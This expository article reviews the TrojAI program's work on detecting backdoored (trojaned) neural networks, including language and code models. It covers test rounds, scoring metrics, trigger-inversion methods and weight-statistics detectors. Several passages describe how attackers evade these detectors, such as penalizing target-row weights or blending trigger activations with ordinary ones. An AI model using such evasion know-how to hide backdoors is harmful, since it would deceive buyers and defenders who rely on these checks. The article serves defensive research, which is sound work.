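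The third round, in December 2020, kept the second round's design but added adversarial training, according to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*. This method mixes in training images that a program has slightly altered to fool the network, so that the network learns to resist such changes. The alterations shifted each color value by up to 4, 8 or 16 steps on a scale of 255 and appeared in 10% or 30% of the training batches. This carried out the 2019 plan to make natural weaknesses rarer in the test models. The fourth round's models were also adversarially trained, according to NIST.

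In 2022 the program moved to object detection, in which a network draws a labeled box around each object it detects. A trigger could now delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its label. In one example, the network misses a zebra with a patch on it but finds all the other zebras. In another, the trigger sits in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art. The test team also gave some polygon triggers a texture, which made them harder to reconstruct. The team built these networks by fine-tuning publicly available ones because training from scratch was not feasible.

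### A simple method for comparison

In *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*, Bajcsy and Majurski (2021) counted eight trojan-related papers from 2017 and 57 from 2020. They wanted a simple method that other detectors should at least be able to beat, and that needed so little computation that it might one day run as a phone app.

Their detector starts by checking whether the network's file size and structure match the standard version of its architecture. It then makes several damaged copies of the network, usually 5 to 15. In each copy it removes or weakens a different group of filters, the small pattern detectors inside an image network, and measures how accurate the copy still is on a few clean images. If a trojan occupies some of the filters, the accuracy of a trojaned network should fall in a different pattern from that of a clean one. A linear formula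 turns the measurements into a score:

f = b₀ + b₁A₁ + b₂A₂ + … + bₙAₙ

Here Aₖ is the accuracy of the k-th damaged copy. The researchers fit the coefficients b separately for each architecture, using models whose labels they know.

The method correctly classified 69.73% of the public first-round models and 82.41% of the second-round ones, where guessing would give 50%. It took less than a minute per model on average, without a graphics processor. But its best average cross-entropy in the first round was 0.580, only about a third of the way from guessing (0.693) to the pass mark. IceTorch did much better than this simple method, scoring 0.225 on the holdout set.

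Surprisingly, the baseline did better on the round with more architectures and more kinds of triggers, perhaps partly because it had fewer models to fit. The first round had about 290 to 400 public models per architecture, and the second had about 50. Choosing the best of many settings for so few models can make a method look more accurate than it is. Bajcsy and Majurski did rule out the simple shortcut of identifying trojaned models by file size.

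### More than 19,000 models

The table groups the program's 19,264 models by domain, with totals summed from the figures Reese and colleagues give for each round. It includes the rounds on mitigation, which means removing or weakening a trojan while keeping the model useful.

| Domain | Rounds | Training | Test | Holdout | All models | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 4,694 | 1,060 | 1,036 | 6,790 | 1,042 |
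| Object detection | 2 | 265 | 329 | 324 | 918 | 208 |
| Text tasks before large language models | 6 | 2,346 | 2,388 | 2,148 | 6,882 | 1,088 |
| Large language models | 3 | 25 | 169 | 0 | 194 | 815 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 588 | 662 | 662 | 1,912 | 61 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 852 | 858 | 858 | 2,568 | 44 |
| Total | 27 | 8,770 | 5,466 | 5,028 | 19,264 | 3,259 |

Large language models make up 1% of the models but take up a quarter of the storage. None of their rounds had a holdout set, which was the program's main check against tuning to the test.

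Training sets shrank over time. The first image round had 1,000 public models, the September 2022 round had 288, and some later rounds in other domains had only a handful. The test team made the sets smaller to encourage detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from a few examples.

The test team also had 28,235 models left over, more than it used. Over half came from the March 2021 text round. Some were extras, and others fell short of the required accuracy or attack success rate. NIST released the leftover models in 2025 with a warning that they may be poorly trained. Excluding the weaker models made the labels more reliable, because a trojan that hardly works is difficult to tell from ordinary errors. But it also means that most scores measure how well detectors find trojans that work well, while a real attacker might accept one that works only some of the time.

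### Why the main score changed

Cross-entropy scores the probability a detector reports, and the early detectors were better at giving the right verdict than at knowing how sure to be. Suppose two detectors are each right about 90 of 100 models, and wrong about the same ten. The first always gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325

and it passes. The second always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, and its average loss is

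0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 4.605 = 0.470

so it fails. The second team can fix this without getting any better at finding trojans. It only has to clip the probabilities, so that anything above 0.9 becomes 0.9 and anything below 0.1 becomes 0.1. Its score is then 0.325 as well.

Reese and colleagues report that the teams learned to clip their answers and spent "significant time" on calibration, which means adjusting probabilities until they match how often the detector is right. Calibration could decide whether a team passed. A detector that always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 has to be right about nearly 93% of the models to pass, but a well-calibrated one needs only about 89%. Some clipping was unavoidable, because a detector that gives a clean model a trojan probability of exactly 1 has an infinite loss under the formula.

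The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure for detection. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so clipping and calibration cannot raise it. Both detectors in the example have the same AUC, which is 0.90 if their errors fall equally on clean and trojaned models. The trojaned model then gets the higher probability in 81% of trojaned-clean pairs, and the two models tie in another 18%, with each tie counting as half.

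This change made sense for comparing research methods, but it removed information a buyer needs. AUC measures how a detector ranks many models, and a buyer may have only one. A detector that gives every trojaned model a probability of 0.03 and every clean one 0.02 has a perfect AUC of 1.0, but a buyer who sees 0.03 would reasonably conclude that the model is almost certainly safe. To use such a detector, somebody has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, and the AUC doesn't show whether the team could have chosen a good one.

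### When trojans are rare

Calibration also depends on how common trojans are. If h is the share of trojaned models that a detector flags, f the share of clean models it flags by mistake, and q the share of all models that are trojaned, then the share of its alarms that are right is

hq / ( hq + f(1 − q) )

If a detector flags 90% of trojaned models (h = 0.9) and 10% of clean ones (f = 0.1), the share of flagged models that are actually trojaned falls from 90% in a balanced set to about 16% when 2% of models are trojaned. The AUC stays at 0.90.

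Cross-entropy would show the difference, but only in a test with rare trojans. The detector that always gives its answer a probability of 0.9 still scores 0.325 on the new mix, far worse than the 0.098 for guessing, because its probabilities are correct only when half the models in the test set are trojaned. If the team recalibrated them so that an alarm meant a 16% chance of a trojan, the score would improve to 0.064. That is better than guessing but still above the 0.049 that the 2019 rule would require.

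There is no sign that any round tested detectors this way. NIST reports that 50% of the models were trojaned in each of the first four image rounds, and it gives the same figure for the August 2022 object-detection round and the September 2022 image round. For a reinforcement-learning round in 2024, NIST mentions only "a known percentage". Since about half of all the models were trojaned, any exception must have been small.

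Balanced sets are easier both to learn from and to test on. If only 2% of the 100 hidden models in the first round had been trojaned, the test would have had only two trojaned models. Once a balanced test has measured h and f, anyone can put a different q into the formula.

The false-alarm rate f is hard to measure accurately enough. If 2% of models are trojaned, a detector that catches 90% of them must flag no more than 1.8% of clean models for at least half of its alarms to be right. The first round's test set had about 50 clean models. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and then only about a quarter of its alarms would be right. Even with no false alarms on the largest test set in the image rounds, which had 144 clean models, the true rate could be as high as 2.1%. The March 2021 text round's test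 set had 252 clean models, enough that a detector with no false alarms would have shown that its rate was below about 1.2%.

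## Detectors that reconstruct the trigger

Many of the best scores in the image rounds came from trigger inversion, a guided search for an input change that makes a network misbehave as a trojan's trigger would. Most of this work builds on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019). Later detectors kept its basic calculation but replaced the parts that were too slow or too narrow for new TrojAI rounds.

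### The smallest trigger for each class

Suppose a network recognizes five kinds of road sign, and a yellow square makes it label any of them "speed limit". A program can make the network label every picture "speed limit" by adding a patch about as large as the square, but it must repaint a good part of each picture to get the label "yield". Wang and colleagues therefore find, for each class, the smallest change that makes the network assign images of all the other classes to it. They then look for a class that needs an unusually small change.

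The change consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a color for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly that color covers the original. A pixel x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A real sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't, so its mask would contain only zeros and ones. Allowing values in between helps the search because the program can calculate whether slightly more or less coverage at each pixel would improve the result.

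For each possible target class t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

ℓ( t, f(x′) ) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the altered image, ℓ is a cross-entropy loss that is low when the network assigns high probability to class t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The penalty λ · |m| keeps the mask small. Without it, the program could paste a whole speed-limit sign over every image and count that as a trigger. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the images to class t.

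Suppose the mask sizes for the five classes are 60, 55, 58, 62 and 12. Their median is 58, and their distances from it are 2, 3, 0, 4 and 46. The median distance is 3. Multiplying it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, gives about 4.4. The last class has an outlier score of 46 / 4.4, or about 10, and the other four score below 1. The threshold is 2, so the detector reports a trojan aimed at the last class.

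With the ordinary mean and standard deviation in place of medians, the last class would score 1.98 and go undetected, because its small mask lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. But the test compares each mask only with the others, so a clean network with a few masks of similar size can set off a false alarm. If the sizes were 61, 60, 59, 58 and 50, for example, the last class would score about 6, although its mask is only slightly smaller than the rest.

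In the original experiments, all six trojaned networks scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The test was less precise at identifying which class the attacker had targeted. In a network that recognizes 1,283 people, it flagged the attacker's target along with 23 people nobody had targeted.

The rebuilt triggers did not always match the real ones. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the real trigger covered 16 pixels, and the search found a 12-pixel version in the same corner. For a face-recognition network that Liu and colleagues had trojaned by retraining, the real trigger covered 3,481 pixels, and the search found one about a tenth as large in a different part of the picture. Such a mismatch would not have lowered a TrojAI detector's score, but it could mislead an analyst who wanted to know what the attacker would put in front of the camera.

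### Ten minutes per model

*Neural Cleanse* took 14.6 seconds per class on the 1,283-person network, or 5.2 hours in all. The class-conditional triggers of the second TrojAI round made the search much longer because it had to cover every pair of classes. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that *Neural Cleanse* could not finish scanning a 23-class network in 15 hours. The round allowed 24 hours for 144 models, or ten minutes each.

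Wang and colleagues had already suggested a shortcut, which was to run a few steps for every class and then continue only with the classes that had the smallest masks. This cut the time for the 1,283-person network by 75%, but on TrojAI models it often dropped the wrong classes. In one second-round network with 14 classes, the true target still had one of the larger masks after ten steps, so the shortcut discarded it. Across the first four rounds, the shortcut classified only 58% of models correctly.

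Shen and colleagues, most of them at Purdue University, treated the choice of classes as a gambling problem. A gambler playing slot machines with unknown odds has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In their detector, K-Arm, each machine, or arm, is one possible trojan. A network with N classes has N arms for triggers that work on every class and N × (N − 1) for triggers that work on only one, so a network with 23 classes has 529 arms.

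The program first shrinks the mask of every arm twice. After that it works on one arm at a time. It picks the arm at random 30% of the time, and otherwise takes the one with the highest value of

(reduction in mask size so far) / (time spent) + 100,000 / (current mask size)

An arm gets more time if its mask keeps shrinking quickly. Mask size matters more once masks are small, because the last term is 100 for a mask of 1,000 and 500 for a mask of 200. The random picks give an arm that starts poorly another chance. For TrojAI models, Shen and colleagues replaced the outlier test with a fixed limit of 300 on the smallest mask.

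They also added a screening step and a symmetry check. The screening step runs clean images through the network and drops any class that the network rarely ranks near the top. This works because the attacker trained the network on pictures of other signs labeled "speed limit", so the network leans slightly toward "speed limit" even when there is no yellow square. The symmetry check then compares both directions of each pair. A trojan usually works in one direction, so if a small patch turns class 4 into class 20 and a similar one turns class 20 into class 4, the two signs probably just look alike.

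The table shows how each step affected the results on the public second-round models.

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | Did not finish | Over 30,000 |
| *Neural Cleanse* with the shortcut | 51% | 3,708 |
| K-Arm | 76% | 1,957 |
| K-Arm with screening | 75% | 141 |
| K-Arm with screening and symmetry check | 89% | 341 |

Without screening, K-Arm would have exceeded the time limit. The symmetry check then raised accuracy from 75% to 89%, which suggests that many of the errors left after screening were false alarms from natural features. The Purdue group later addressed this problem with a separate filter called Ex-Ray.

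These comparisons left out models with photo-filter triggers because some of the rival methods could not handle them. NIST's hidden test sets included filters, and K-Arm's AUC there was 0.90 or 0.91 in each of the first four rounds. When the paper appeared, K-Arm ranked first on the leaderboards for the first and third rounds and second on the other two. One weakness was that in about one in ten of the trojaned public models the team sampled, the true target never ended up with the smallest mask.

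Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time to scan networks than *Neural Cleanse* and a scanner called ABS. In the first round, where a network had only five possible targets, K-Arm took only 56% less time than *Neural Cleanse*. ABS instead saves time by raising the values of individual neurons and searching for a trigger only where this causes a consistent misclassification. In one first-round network, ABS ranked the neuron that carried the trojan 134th but examined only the top ten.

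Scanning time became a problem again with object detection networks, because they evaluate many overlapping boxes in each picture and a trigger could affect any of them. According to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. The Purdue group's ODSCAN starts with all the boxes and gradually narrows to those that respond most strongly, which cuts the time to a few hundred seconds. It averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models from two rounds, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

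### Looking for a trigger in one piece

A program that can adjust every pixel separately often finds scattered specks that fool the network but look nothing like a sticker. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, dealt with this by favoring masks that form a single connected piece. Their detector, TopoTrigger, came from Stony Brook University and SRI International.

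To count the pieces, imagine the mask as a flooded landscape in which the height at each point is the mask value. As the water drains, islands appear at the peaks and merge when the land between them emerges. Every island except the most prominent one adds a penalty of

(height at which it appears − height at which it merges)²

Suppose the mask has a main peak and a smaller one of height 0.6, with a pass at height 0.2 between them. The smaller peak adds (0.6 − 0.2)², or 0.16. The program can reduce this by flattening the smaller peak or raising the pass, and either change leaves one piece. The rule doesn't prescribe a shape, so it suits TrojAI's irregular polygons.

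TopoTrigger also avoids going through the classes one by one. It searches for a trigger that lowers the network's confidence in the correct class and accepts whatever wrong class results. That class may not be the attacker's target, so the program searches three times and rewards each new candidate for differing from the earlier ones. A small classifier then uses the candidates' size, position, number of pieces and effect on the network's output to predict whether the network has a trojan. This classifier has to be trained on labeled reference models. Its AUC on fourth-round models was 0.77 with 25 reference models and 0.92 with 800.

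Hu and colleagues tested TopoTrigger on public models from the first four rounds, holding some back from training each time, and got AUCs of 0.90, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.92. The best older method in each round reached 0.71, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58. In the fourth round, searching only once reduced TopoTrigger's AUC from 0.92 to 0.85. Removing the preference for connected masks reduced it only to 0.89. That smaller drop could be chance, since results varied by about 0.05 from one split of the models to another, but the preference did shorten the search from about 50 steps to 30.

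The newer methods' lead over older ones is hard to measure. On the public first-round models, Hu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.50 for *Neural Cleanse*, while Shen and colleagues report 0.73. For DLTND, another inversion method, they report 0.61 and 0.86 respectively. The scores evidently depend heavily on how researchers set up a rival's software. NIST's leaderboard largely avoided this problem because each team tuned and submitted its own detector.

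### Triggers that are not patches

Photo filters used as triggers leave no small patch to find. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents FeatureRE, a method that detects them by moving the search inside the network. The work came from a group at Rutgers University, led by a different Wang from the one behind *Neural Cleanse*.

They split the network at its last convolutional layer, one of the layers that detect visual patterns. The layers up to that point turn a picture into a list of activations, and the remaining layers turn the activations into a class. In the trojaned networks they examined, a small group of neurons took nearly the same values whenever the trigger was present, whatever else the picture showed. This makes sense because a trigger has to override the picture's content. The activations of triggered pictures therefore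 lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface on which some coordinates are fixed and the others can vary.

FeatureRE searches for these neurons, limited to 5% of the layer, while training a small image-editing network to produce the trigger. The edited images must stay close to the originals and give nearly constant values on the chosen neurons. If setting the neurons to those values makes the model classify more than 80% of the test images as the target class, the detector reports a trojan.

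For each of the four triggers in the table, the group trained 20 trojaned and 20 clean networks on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | K-Arm accuracy | FeatureRE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 98% |
| Photo filter | 50% | 93% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 73% | 93% |
| A different trigger for each picture | 55% | 95% |

K-Arm found none of the 20 networks with filter triggers, so its 50% accuracy came entirely from the clean networks. The comparison is a little unfair, since Shen and colleagues had said that their published method did not cover filters. Their leaderboard entries presumably detected filter triggers some other way.

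FeatureRE's average accuracy across all the data sets was 93%. It needed about ten clean pictures per class, roughly what the second TrojAI round supplied, and became much less accurate with fewer. TrojAI funded the work, but the paper's tests used standard academic data sets, so they don't show how the method would have ranked in a round. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the network so that the trigger's activations mix with the ordinary ones. Detection accuracy fell to 65%, but the network's accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a buyer might notice.

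The same group tried to cover more kinds of trigger with a single search. In the method of Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, the program first converts the picture into another representation, applies a mask and pattern there, and converts it back:

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ )

Here φ is the conversion, and the program searches for it along with the mask and the pattern. This helps with triggers such as a faint ripple across a whole picture. The ripple changes every pixel, but it changes only one entry in a representation that lists the strength of each possible ripple, so the mask is small again.

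*UNICORN* reports that its rebuilt triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.60% across eight kinds of attack. This rate measures how often the triggers fool trojaned networks, not how accurately the method detects those networks. To detect trojans, the search must also find no working trigger in clean networks, and allowing more kinds of change makes it more likely to find one.

An attacker can split a trigger between a picture and a question about it, so that neither half works alone. SRI's TIJO, a detector for networks that answer questions about pictures, searches for both halves together. Reese and colleagues report that it raised the AUC on a public set of such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

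### Searching for words

Inversion works on pictures because colors can change in small steps, but there is no word halfway between "good" and "silver". The software that turns text into numbers is also a kind of lookup table, so a program cannot calculate which small change to a word would help.

PICCOLO, another detector from the Purdue group, avoids this problem by replacing the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. As Reese and colleagues explain, it also rewrites the lookup as a series of matrix multiplications. PICCOLO can then calculate how the network's answer would change if a little probability moved from "good" to "silver", for example. It inserts this blended word into sample sentences and adjusts the blend until the network misclassifies them. If the blend is a single real word, with probability 1 for that word and 0 for all others,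 the rewritten network gives the same answer as the original.

The search rarely recovers the exact trigger, especially when the trigger is a phrase of unknown length. PICCOLO therefore takes the most likely words from the blend and tests whether the network is unusually sensitive to any one of them. If the trigger were "silver morning train", finding "silver" could be enough to detect the trojan.

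The Purdue group evaluated PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, from three TrojAI text rounds and two published attacks. It had an AUC of around 0.9 and took first place in the sixth round, which tested models that judge reviews, and the seventh, which tested models that pick out names in text.

A blend of words can fool a network even though no single word in it does. The group's next detector, DBS, uses a setting called temperature to push the blend toward one word. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 99.3% and 0.7% at 0.2. Starting at a low temperature tends to trap the search on a word that barely works, so DBS starts at a higher temperature and lowers it during the search. On 1,584 models from the sixth to eighth rounds and 120 with newer attacks, DBS was more accurate than four older methods.

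### Results across the rounds

Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitive rounds", especially as models grew larger. They list scores for three teams' inversion methods across 17 rounds. The table gives the image and text results up to early 2023, with AUC first and cross-entropy second.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
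| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 6.19 | 0.88 / 0.47 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 1.54 | 0.91 / 0.37 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.61 / 1.35 | 0.93 / 0.34 |
| Review sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.31 | – |
| Review sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.79 | – |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.51 | – |
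| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 / 0.31 | 0.84 / 0.60 | – |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.85 / 0.48 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 / 0.17 | – | – |
| Images, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 / 0.48 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 / 0.28 | – | – |

All 11 of Purdue's entries beat the pass mark of about 0.347, and their scores vary much less than the other teams' do. Indiana's cross-entropy of 6.19 in August 2020 is about nine times what guessing would score. Its AUC of 0.71 shows that the detector had learned something, so it must have been far too confident when it was wrong. Purdue's success is therefore as much evidence about its engineering as about inversion in general.

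The list of 17 rounds also overstates the case for inversion, because it includes two reinforcement learning rounds in which SRI scored a perfect AUC with a different kind of method. That method measures how strongly each part of the input affects an agent's decisions, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explicitly invert a trigger. For large language models, the Purdue group had to change the approach again and search for the attacker's output instead of the trigger.

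Inversion takes a lot of computation and careful tuning, but its more serious limitation is that it can find only the forms of trigger its designers allowed for. TrojAI teams could learn which forms to expect by studying a round's public models, but a buyer who downloads a network doesn't have that information. Reese and colleagues add that inversion can struggle when several triggers lead to the same class, or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. Although the 2019 call had barred funded teams from inventing trojans that evade detection, researchers in the program also showed that attackers can evade gradient-based inversion.

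Researchers outside the program have found similar gaps. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) points out that inversion methods struggle when the trigger differs from picture to picture. They also struggle when one trigger turns each class into a different wrong class, because no single target then stands out. The same team found that existing scanners performed much worse on trojaned networks that had undergone adversarial training. K-Arm did well on such networks in TrojAI's third round, with an AUC of 0.91, but only a minority of those networks' training batches contained altered images.

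Mirzaei and colleagues' own detector, TRODO, works without assumptions about the trigger's form. It takes pictures so distorted that they belong to no class, changes them slightly and measures how much more confident the network becomes. A large increase suggests a trojan. TRODO correctly classified 90.7% of models when it had a few clean training images to distort, and 79.4% when it used unrelated pictures.

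## Detectors that read the weights

Unlike trigger inversion, weight analysis doesn't have to assume anything about the form of the trigger, because it never runs the model. A program calculates statistics from the stored weights, such as their average or spread in each layer, and uses them to estimate how likely the network is to contain a trojan. The same approach works on a sign classifier, a malware filter or a text model, and it usually takes seconds per model. But the result is only a probability. Reese and colleagues point out that inversion can produce the trigger itself as evidence, while a weight detector gives an analyst nothing to prove that an alarm is correct.

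### An outlier in the last layer

The simplest method uses only the last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies each feature it found in the picture by the matching weight in that class's row and adds the results. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues found that the row for the attacker's target class tends to have unusually large weights.

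The reason lies in how training adjusts the rows. After each example, the row for class i changes by

η · (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) · z

where z is the list of features, η is the step size, yᵢ is 1 if the example's label is class i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the probability the network gave to class i. The difference in brackets is positive only when the label is class i. In most networks the features cannot be negative, so each example raises the weights in the row for its own label and lowers them in the others. In a clean sign classifier, only speed-limit signs raise the "speed limit" row. In a trojaned one, stop signs, yield signs and all other signs with a yellow square have that label too, so they all raise the same row.

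Suppose the five rows of a network sum to 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 4.4. Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample, divides the gap between the two largest values by the whole range:

Q = (4.4 − 2.4) / (4.4 − 2.0) = 2.0 / 2.4 = 0.83

The 5% critical value for five numbers is 0.71, so the last row is a significant outlier and its class is probably the target. The test needs no images and no other models for comparison.

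Fields and colleagues tested it on 174 trojaned and 502 clean TrojAI networks. With a cutoff of 0.38, it missed 2% of the networks with polygon triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Photo-filter triggers were harder to detect. The paper's text gives a 2% miss rate for them at a 9% false-alarm rate, but its table of error rates gives 16.3% at the same false-alarm rate. The table's figure is more plausible because the paper also notes that more of the filter models had low scores. The team chose all these cutoffs using the same networks it scored, so the results look slightly better than they would on new models.

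The explanation applies only to triggers that work on every class. If the square affects only stop signs, the "speed limit" row gains from just one extra class. Two triggers with different targets can also make each other harder to detect. If the row sums were 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 4.3 and 4.4, Q would be only 0.04. In one network that estimates people's ages, the trojan raised the target row, but the row started so low that it still didn't stand out.

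An attacker who knows the test can evade it by penalizing large weights in the target row during training. When the team tried this on German traffic signs, the outlier disappeared. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the trigger's success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. Fields and colleagues argue that either the lower accuracy or a cluster of nearly identical negative weights left by the penalty could reveal the attack. As with *BadNets*, a buyer would need a clean network for comparison to notice such a small drop, and an attacker could try to hide the cluster too.

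### Statistics from every layer

Most weight detectors use all the layers and learn from labeled models which numbers matter. The team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) calculated many statistics for each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer. These included norms, which measure the overall size of the weights. For example, a layer with the weights 3 and 4 has a norm of √(3² + 4²), or 5. The team also used histograms, which count how many weights fall into each range, and singular values, which measure how strongly a layer amplifies its input in different directions. A layer that triples one feature and leaves another unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1. The team fed these statistics to a standard classifier, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

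*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trojaned networks have larger weights than clean ones, as one might expect because a small trigger has to have a large effect. On networks from the September 2022 image round, the average norm separated trojaned networks from clean ones no better than chance. But a random forest that used the norm of each layer separately classified 64% of new models correctly. Huster and colleagues had no strong explanation for why the norms contain some information about trojans, and without a theory of what to look for, a detector has to learn it from examples.

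Reese and colleagues report these results for ICSI's detector:

| Round | Task | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy | Minutes for all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | PDF malware | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 2,059 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 |
| 17 | Malware | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 |
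| 18 | Malware | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 |

According to NIST, the networks in round 12 were small classifiers that classify a PDF file from a list of its features. Most of these scores are excellent for so little computing time. Round 13 took 34 hours because the team extracted many more features and calculated singular values for many layers, and the result was still mediocre. In round 18, the detector's cross-entropy was worse than guessing, although it had done almost perfectly on two earlier malware rounds, so it is hard to predict from the type of task alone how well the method will work.

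### Using the weights directly

Huster and colleagues, most of them at Peraton Labs, skipped the summaries and asked whether a linear formula could separate clean models from trojaned ones using individual weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the models by architecture and train a separate detector for each group, so that every model in a group has the same list of weights.
2. If the models are all fine-tuned versions of one published network, subtract that parent's weights, which leaves only the changes. Then divide each block of weights by its standard deviation.
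3. Find the 25 blocks that best separate clean from trojaned models on their own, and keep the 1,000 most informative individual weights from them.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 weights by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

In the third step, the program calculates the AUC of each weight used alone as a detector. It keeps the weights whose AUC is farthest from 0.5 in either direction. A weight with an AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because the formula can give it a negative coefficient.

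The table shows the leaderboard AUC for the standard method and two variants. The number of labeled models is the average for each architecture.

| Round and task | Labeled models | Standard method | Parent not subtracted | Weights sorted | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 72 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, images | 96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 40 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
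| 14, reinforcement learning | 119 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 40 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 111 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Apart from round 13, the results are strong for such a simple method. Huster and colleagues ran the same procedure on every round, while most competing teams adapted their detectors to each one.

### Neurons in a different order

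The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the network's list of weights but not its answers. A layer with only ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. When two networks start training from different random weights, the neuron that detects red edges may be third in one and eighth in the other. A formula that compares their weights position by position would then compare the weights of unrelated neurons.

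Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the weights in each block by size. The lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8). The first feature is then always the smallest weight, whichever neuron it came from. Sorting keeps every value but discards the information about which neurons each weight connects.

To test this, the team trained 400 small networks from scratch to recognize pictures of clothing, with two kinds of trigger. Detection was very poor without sorting, but with it, 20 labeled networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95. The gains were also large on randomly initialized networks from a separate 2022 contest, where the AUC for one architecture rose from 0.44 to 0.90.

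Fine-tuned networks, by contrast, inherit the parent's neurons in the parent's order, so the same position usually means the same thing in each copy. Sorting removes that information. In the question-answering round, it lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. In the September 2022 image round, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture in a separate comparison, although the sorted and unsorted versions tied on the leaderboard. The reinforcement learning rounds fit this pattern less well. Those networks started from random weights, but the unsorted method did at least as well as the sorted one, so the networks must have had something else in common that the detector could use.

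SRI International instead designed a classifier whose answer cannot depend on the order. For three weights x₁, x₂ and x₃, a general formula with terms up to the second power has 13 coefficients. If the formula has to give the same result for every ordering, only four remain:

a + b · Σxᵢ + c · Σxᵢ² + d · (Σxᵢ)²

The number of coefficients doesn't grow with the number of weights, so the classifier has much less to learn. On the PDF malware round, a version that used the raw weights reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that used histograms. But analyzing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights exceeded the memory of a 24 GB graphics processor, so SRI tested this version only on that round's small networks.

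### More room to hide in large models

A small network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task has to change some of them noticeably to learn a trojan as well, while a large network can spread the trojan over many tiny changes. ICSI held the data and trigger type fixed and found that detection became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues caution that larger models also yield more features, so the detector needs more labeled examples, and that different architectures are not strictly comparable.

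The linear method also did worse on question answering with RoBERTa than with two simpler language models. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the last-layer outlier in trojaned models that analyze programs and didn't find it. They suggest the models' size helped hide it. They also note that their triggers, such as pieces of code that never run, may require much smaller changes than a photo filter does.

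Huster and colleagues propose that developers avoid models much larger than a task requires, so that tampering would be easier to notice. That might be practical for a malware filter, but it is harder to imagine for language models, whose main attraction is that one large model can do many tasks.

### How much the test format helped

The linear method relied on three things that TrojAI supplied and a buyer might not have: a set of labeled models, hidden models made by a similar process, and often a known parent.

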